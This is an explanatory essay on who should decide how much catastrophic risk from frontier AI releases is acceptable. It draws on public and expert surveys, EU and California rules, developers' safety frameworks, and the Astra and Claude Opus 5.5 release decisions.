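The disagreement doesn't seem to come from the public overestimating how likely everything is. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a major AI-driven harm was by 2050, the public gave it a 35% chance, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

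The ratings are too coarse to tell the regulator what people would accept. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper about the German public, gives average ratings on a scale from −100% to +100%, rounded here to whole numbers:

| Within ten years... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68% | 68% | −27% | −66% |
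| AI knows all about the respondent | 44% | 61% | −22% | −47% |
| Humans lose control of AI | 18% | 57% | −24% | −46% |
| AI knows the respondent's secrets | 18% | 46% | −35% | −46% |

People rated AI that humans can no longer control and AI that knows their secrets as almost equally bad. They may have pictured a program that won't close rather than a disaster, or they may have had only a few seconds to think about each statement. Either way, the ratings don't show that the public would pay as much to prevent one as the other. People rated criminal misuse, the closest of the four to the regulator's case, as the worst.

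### Judging a trade-off without understanding it

These results strengthen an objection to the whole division of labour. According to this objection, if citizens do not understand what they are trading, their answer is not a judgment about the trade-off, and deferring to it means accepting whatever answer the question happened to prompt.

A strict version of the objection, which requires a full understanding of both sides of a trade-off, would disqualify everyone. Patients consent to surgery without knowing much anatomy, because they have to weigh pain, disability, recovery and the chance of each. Surgeons know more about the operation, but they are no better placed than a pianist to decide how much she should risk to stop her hand aching. Similarly, a machine-learning specialist may have no idea what an epidemic does to a town with one small hospital.

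The objection is stronger where people have no ordinary experience to draw on. Patients can meet someone who has had the operation, but nobody can describe from experience life after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or a world of unlimited wealth. A hundredfold difference between two tiny probabilities also means little to someone who has nothing to compare it with, as the chemical plant experiment showed. And citizens sometimes need to know how a technology works to understand their options. If they do not know that people can keep copying a published model forever, they may accept a release because they assume it can be reversed.

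The test should therefore be whether a missing piece of knowledge would change a citizen's answer. Learning how engineers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model would probably not change anyone's answer, but learning whether anyone can recall the model clearly could. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory drew a related conclusion from the work on constructed preferences. They compared the person who asks such questions to an architect, who helps people build a defensible view, rather than an archaeologist, who digs up an existing one. This role gives the questioner a lot of influence over people's views, so the regulator should publish the materials it gives citizens and let critics of the developer see them first.

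### The least the 100 citizens must know

In the regulator's case, each citizen should be able to explain the following before voting:

- **The options.** The citizen knows what would happen under each one, including refusal, and whether anyone could reverse it later.
- **The harm and the benefit.** This means what an attack and an epidemic would be like, which treatments might arrive sooner, and who would be affected by each.
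- **The size of the chances.** The citizen can put the figures in order and say roughly how they compare with two or three familiar risks.
- **The assumption that matters most.** The citizen knows that the estimate depends on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or laboratory skill.
- **The source of the figures.** The citizen knows who produced them, who paid for the work and what the specialists could not test.

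None of this requires programming or statistics, but the fourth item is technical, and some members will need it explained twice. Facilitators can check understanding by asking people to put the disagreement in their own words. They can also ask the same citizen about a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a chance of 1 in 100,000. Someone who gives the same answer to both may not have taken in the numbers, or may consistently hold that no company should impose any risk of this kind on people who have not agreed to it. Facilitators need to ask for a reason to find out which.

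### A poor question

Suppose that the regulator asks:

*What chance of an AI catastrophe would you accept in return for the benefits of AI? Move the slider to a figure between 0% and 100%.*

Real surveys contain similar questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. On such a slider, a citizen whose limit is 1 in 10,000 has to choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is 100 times too high. Because the slider starts at zero, the regulator would also find it hard to tell a citizen who accepts no risk from one who never moved the slider.

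The question's wording is no better than its scale. "Catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths or eight billion, and "the benefits of AI" could mean cures for diseases or a better search engine. The question doesn't specify a time period. It also covers all AI, while the regulator has to decide about one model.

Stating the outcomes more vividly would not be enough. *Should we build ASI*, an informal online vote about artificial superintelligence, offers a 90% chance of a utopia without disease and a 10% chance that every human being dies. The stakes are clear, but the only answers are to build it or not, so a person who would wait twenty years for better odds has to vote as if waiting were impossible. The vote also presents the 10% as a figure experts are confident about, although they disagree widely.

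### A better question

A better version might read as follows. It uses the same specialists' estimates for release as before, and the other figures are invented.

*A company wants to release an AI model that may speed up medical research and may also help someone carry out a biological attack. Such an attack would kill at least 1,000 people, and specialists cannot rule out a million. The table describes three options over the next five years.*

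| | Refuse release | Accredited laboratories only | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an attack | None from this model | About 10 in a million (range 1 to 100) | About 100 in a million (range 10 to 1,000) |
| Lives saved by faster research | None | 0 to 180 | 0 to 200 |
| Who gains most | Companies with rival models | Patients, large laboratories and the developer | The same, plus smaller laboratories and everyday users |
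| Who bears the harm | Patients who wait longer for treatment | Anyone an epidemic reaches, and most of all people with poor health care | The same people, with a higher chance of an attack |
| Can anyone stop it later? | Nothing to stop | Yes, the regulator can suspend access within a day | Only if the developer never publishes the model's files |

1. *Put the three options in order. Are there any you could not accept?*
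2. *What were your main reasons?*
3. *Would your order change if the true chance of an attack were at the top of its range, or at the bottom?*
4. *What conditions would you attach to your first choice? Would any condition make you change your order?*
5. *For public release with these benefits, what is the highest added chance of an attack you would accept? Choose 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in a million, or "none", or "I can't give a number".*

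All the chances are out of a million, so citizens don't have to work out whether 1 in 10,000 is larger than 1 in 100,000. They compare options before they name a figure, and the ranges show them how uncertain the specialists are. The opening sentences also matter, because the choice can depend on how many people an attack would kill. If an attack killed exactly 1,000 people, public release would add about 0.1 expected deaths, and a citizen who counted only lives would favour it unless the research was nearly worthless. If an attack killed a million, public release would add 100 expected deaths, which is in the middle of the range for lives saved. A citizen who still prefers the laboratories in the first case probably cares about something else, such as control or fairness, and can say so when answering the second question.

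The question is also flawed. People choosing among three options often pick the middle one because it looks like a compromise, and here it also looks like a bargain. In the last item, putting 100 in a million at the centre of the list makes that figure look normal. The regulator could give different versions to different people and compare the answers, but 100 citizens are too few. With 50 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of almost 20 percentage points. A trial on 1,000 members of the public would reduce that to about 6 points and cost far less than the assembly.

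Some citizens will contradict themselves. One might rank public release first and then accept a chance of only 1 in a million, although the table puts the chance for public release at about 100 in a million. Students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments did something similar, so a contradiction doesn't mean the citizen was careless. The facilitator should show the citizen both answers and ask which to change, without suggesting one. Averaging the answers would produce a preference the citizen never expressed.

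The regulator also has to decide how to combine the 100 citizens' limits into one. Suppose 20 citizens accept no added risk, 35 accept up to 10 in a million and 45 accept up to 1,000 in a million. If at least half the citizens had to find the limit acceptable, it would be 10 in a million, and the regulator would refuse a public release with an added risk of 100 in a million. If the approval of 40 citizens were enough, the limit would be 1,000 in a million and the release could go ahead. If 90 had to approve, no added risk would be allowed. The regulator is making a value judgment when it decides how many people must agree before everyone is exposed to a danger, and it should settle that number with the citizens before anyone sees their answers.

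## Checking a developer's claim that a risk is acceptable

In the invented case, the 100 citizens name a limit and the regulator applies it. With real frontier models, the developer itself usually decides how much risk is acceptable, tests its model against that limit, and publishes a document explaining why the release can go ahead. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to describe how they do this, but mostly let them choose the limit. Readers of such a document have to find the value judgment, which may be a single adjective in a long technical report.

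### The EU's rules on acceptance

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, also hosts a copy of the rules on acceptance, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the Code agrees to the following steps:

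1. It identifies each systemic risk and divides it into tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of euros, but it can also be a word such as "moderate".
3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for mistakes. For example, testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or users may find a way around the safeguards.
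4. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
5. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and says under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail.

The last duty is especially useful because it gives outsiders something to watch for after the release. But the Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, even though a company has to justify why its tiers keep each risk "acceptable". One company could accept ten times as much risk as another, and both could write a coherent justification.

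The public has a small part in this process. The Code lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the methods a company can use to gather information about a model's effects, but the company can choose other methods. In this role, lay people provide evidence but do not judge what is acceptable. The company must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, though it could apparently comply by saying that it consults nobody.

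The Code also reflects a judgment about baselines. It exempts a company from its rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing new, but it also means that one developer's decision to publish a powerful model lowers the standard for other developers.

The Commission can still disagree with a company. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, get access to models and recall them. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* also says that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. If the Commission recalled a model because it considered the risk too high, officials would be making the value judgment instead of the company, but citizens would still have no part in it.

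### What developers' frameworks commit them to

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

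Under the criteria, a company should state its risk tolerance as the probability and severity of harm it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerances. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides how much protection is enough. Outsiders can't easily examine an implicit tolerance or notice when it loosens. For example, a company might promise in its framework to release a model only if the remaining risk of a biological attack is "acceptable". It could then accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 this year and 1 in 1,000 next year without changing the framework's wording.

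Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, the law may give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

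The scores measure the content of the frameworks, not what the companies do, and they depend on the choice of criteria and weights. They also reflect the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But companies would not solve the problem of undefined tolerances just by copying one another. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers tolerances.

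### What experts think about who should decide

In September and October 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed experts on how to set thresholds for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings of the statements most relevant to who makes the value judgment.

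| Question | Answer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
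| | The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |
| What should a limit on risk rest on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | People's revealed preferences | −0.02 |

The experts gave their lowest rating of all 98 statements to the idea that companies alone should set thresholds, yet this is close to how most limits on frontier AI are set. Their main worry was probably bias, since they gave the second-highest rating, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

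The rating for people's preferences is easy to misread because Schuett and colleagues defined revealed preferences as the risks that people seem to accept in common activities such as driving. This is Chauncey Starr's method from 1969, and the experts had good reason to be lukewarm about it. None of the statements about what a limit should rest on was about asking people how much AI risk they would accept. "Expert opinion" meant surveying a diverse set of experts about the level of risk they consider acceptable. The participants therefore gave mild support to letting experts make the value judgment, but had no chance to say whether citizens should make it instead.

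Some participants warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input. This is a good reason not to ask citizens to estimate the probability of an attack, but a weaker reason not to ask what probability they would tolerate.

The survey also asked whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Participants from private companies averaged −0.08, and the others averaged 0.70. Without a risk threshold, a company can say what a model must not be able to do without saying how much harm it is willing to risk. The sample did not balance the two groups well, so the gap is only suggestive.

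A public consultation at about the same time drew 45 participants. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and several people who worked on AI policy, so the consultation can't show what the general public thinks.

In November 2024, the OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed the preliminary results. Some members wanted to separate risk tolerance, which is normative, from the level of risk, which can be assessed empirically (OECD, 2025). Advocates of citizens' assemblies propose the same division of labour. Members also suggested that a threshold suits cases where risk rises substantially above a certain value, and gave speed limits as an example. But driving becomes more dangerous gradually as speed increases. A speed limit is a round number that trades safety against travel time, so it better illustrates a value judgment that people have become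 used to.

A few months later, the AI Action Summit in Paris included a panel on thresholds, held on 7 February according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. The speakers came from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's summary reports that they considered thresholds "laden with value judgements", because setting one means deciding how safe is safe enough. They added that numbers can hide this. A limit of 1 in 10,000 sounds like an engineering result, but it may describe the same policy as "we will accept a small chance of a thousand deaths", which sounds like a choice. The speakers wanted the public to help set thresholds, along with governments, developers and others.

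### Six questions for a published decision

A reader can look for the value judgment in a developer's announcement or safety report by asking six questions.

- **What did the developer estimate?** It may have estimated the chance of a harm, or only measured what the model can do. The reader should note which harm the estimate covers, over what period, and whether it assumes that safeguards work. The estimate may also leave out dangers nobody listed, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.
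- **What limit did it apply?** A good limit is precise enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed it. The reader should also check what happens then, because some limits trigger extra safeguards and others stop a release.
- **Who chose the limit, and when?** If the developer chose or changed the limit after seeing the test results, it may have picked one that the model would pass.
- **Where did the burden of proof lie?** "We found no evidence of danger" may mean only that the tests were short. "We found evidence that the model cannot do this" is a stronger claim. By the error-cost rule, the difference matters most when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.
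- **What was the baseline?** The added risk can look larger or smaller depending on whether the developer compared the model with a world without AI, its own previous model or rivals' models.
- **Whom did it consult?** Outside experts who check the tests are helping with the estimate. They may have had no say in the limit.

If a document leaves a question unanswered, the release may still have been right, but the reader has to take that part of the decision on trust.

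### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations.

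| Question | What the statements show | What a reader should look for next |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI estimate? | What Astra can do | The chance of serious harm with the safeguards in place |
| What limit did it apply? | The Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release | How strong the safeguards had to be |
| Who chose it? | OpenAI, in its own framework | Whether anyone else could have refused the release |
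| Where did the burden of proof lie? | In August, on showing that Astra was below Critical | Where it lay when OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| What was the baseline? | None for the Critical level, which describes what a model can do regardless of its rivals | Whether the release decision took rivals' models into account |
| Whom did it consult? | Experts, who helped assess Astra's capabilities | Who they were, and whether anyone outside OpenAI had a say in the limit |

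Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the phrase "rule out" in the August announcement is useful only if OpenAI had some standard for how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI was cautious and gave the warning before it was sure, which makes sense if missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI made that judgment on the public's behalf, though many citizens would probably agree with it.

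By September, the burden of proof mattered less, because OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human direction. Testers can investigate most of this, but somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "well-protected".

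Under OpenAI's framework, reaching the "Critical" level meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, not that it was too dangerous to release, and the rollout began two days after the announcement. OpenAI made the value judgment separately, when it decided that the risk remaining after the safeguards was worth taking. To evaluate that decision, citizens would need to know how often the safeguards fail, what an attacker could do when they fail, and who benefits from the release.

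### Anthropic and Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. It described the risk as "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026. A reader should ask what caused this one-word change.

The first step is to check that both descriptions refer to the same harm, over the same period and with comparable safeguards. If they do, Anthropic may have found that the newer model was more dangerous. It may also have become less confident in the evidence for the model's safety, or decided to use the words differently, but neither would be a change in the model.

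The words alone also can't show how large the change was. A change from "very low" to "low" could be an increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The first increase might not affect any citizen's view, but the second could exceed the risk many people would accept. A developer could attach a range of probabilities to each term, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and even wide ranges would help.

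Anthropic released both models, the one rated "very low" risk and the one rated "low", so it treated both levels as acceptable. This doesn't show that it relaxed its limit, because "low" may always have been within it. But if the limit isn't written down, a reader can't tell whether a further increase, perhaps to "moderate", would stop a release. Each increase can look small on its own, so the reader should compare each new rating with a fixed limit as well as with the last rating.

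Publishing the change was useful in itself. A developer that rated every model's risk "very low" would face fewer questions, so regulators should not punish a company just for reporting a higher risk than before.

### The case for deciding in-house

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and it can act quickly. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the rollout in 27 days. No government could have recruited 100 citizens, briefed them and heard their recommendations in that time. Some risks arise before release, while a company trains and tests a model, and OpenAI's August statements called for stronger safeguards at that stage too. An outside body that decided only on releases would act too late to address those risks.

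Developers can also argue that a fixed limit would be premature. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain. Experts in the OECD and GovAI survey were neutral on average (0.00) about whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason to avoid strict rules, such as a ban on releasing any model above a risk threshold. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a strict rule might block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Publishing every detail of the tests could also help attackers.

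These are good reasons for the developer to do much of the measuring and to handle emergencies, but weaker reasons for it to choose the limit. OpenAI can know how Astra finds security flaws without knowing how much risk a hospital's patients should bear so that software companies can have a better tool. The limit can also be set in advance. An assembly that met a year earlier could have decided what rate of safeguard failure it would tolerate for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI could then have applied that limit within its 27 days.

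### The case for deciding outside

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everyone. They point out that food and drug makers cannot be the only judges of their own products' safety. Their AI example is Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google had set the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and chosen the response.

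The conflict of interest is the strongest part of this argument. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money if it finds the risk unacceptable, and even honest staff may interpret "acceptable" generously. The comparison with drugs is less exact, because drug regulators can usually look at trials in patients before approving a medicine, and no similar trial is possible for a catastrophe. An outside body would face the same uncertainty as the developer, but it would have less reason to resolve doubts in favour of release.

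Newman and colleagues propose that governments, academics, research organisations and civil society groups help set thresholds as well as check them. They doubt that joint industry bodies are independent, because these bodies get nearly all their funding from the leading developers. They also recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons to discrimination. These thresholds are a useful starting point for companies and governments, but academics have no more authority than engineers to decide how much risk other people should bear. Replacing a company's experts with a university's would reduce the conflict of interest but still exclude citizens from the decision.

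In the regulator's case, the division could be fairly simple. The citizens set the limit in advance, the developer answers the six questions in its application, and the regulator publishes the answers with its decision. The developer would still have a reason to report an estimate just below the limit. The experts in the survey took this danger seriously, giving an average score of 1.44 to the statement that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold. So if outsiders choose the limit, the regulator also needs outsiders to check the estimate, with enough access to the model to repeat the most important tests.
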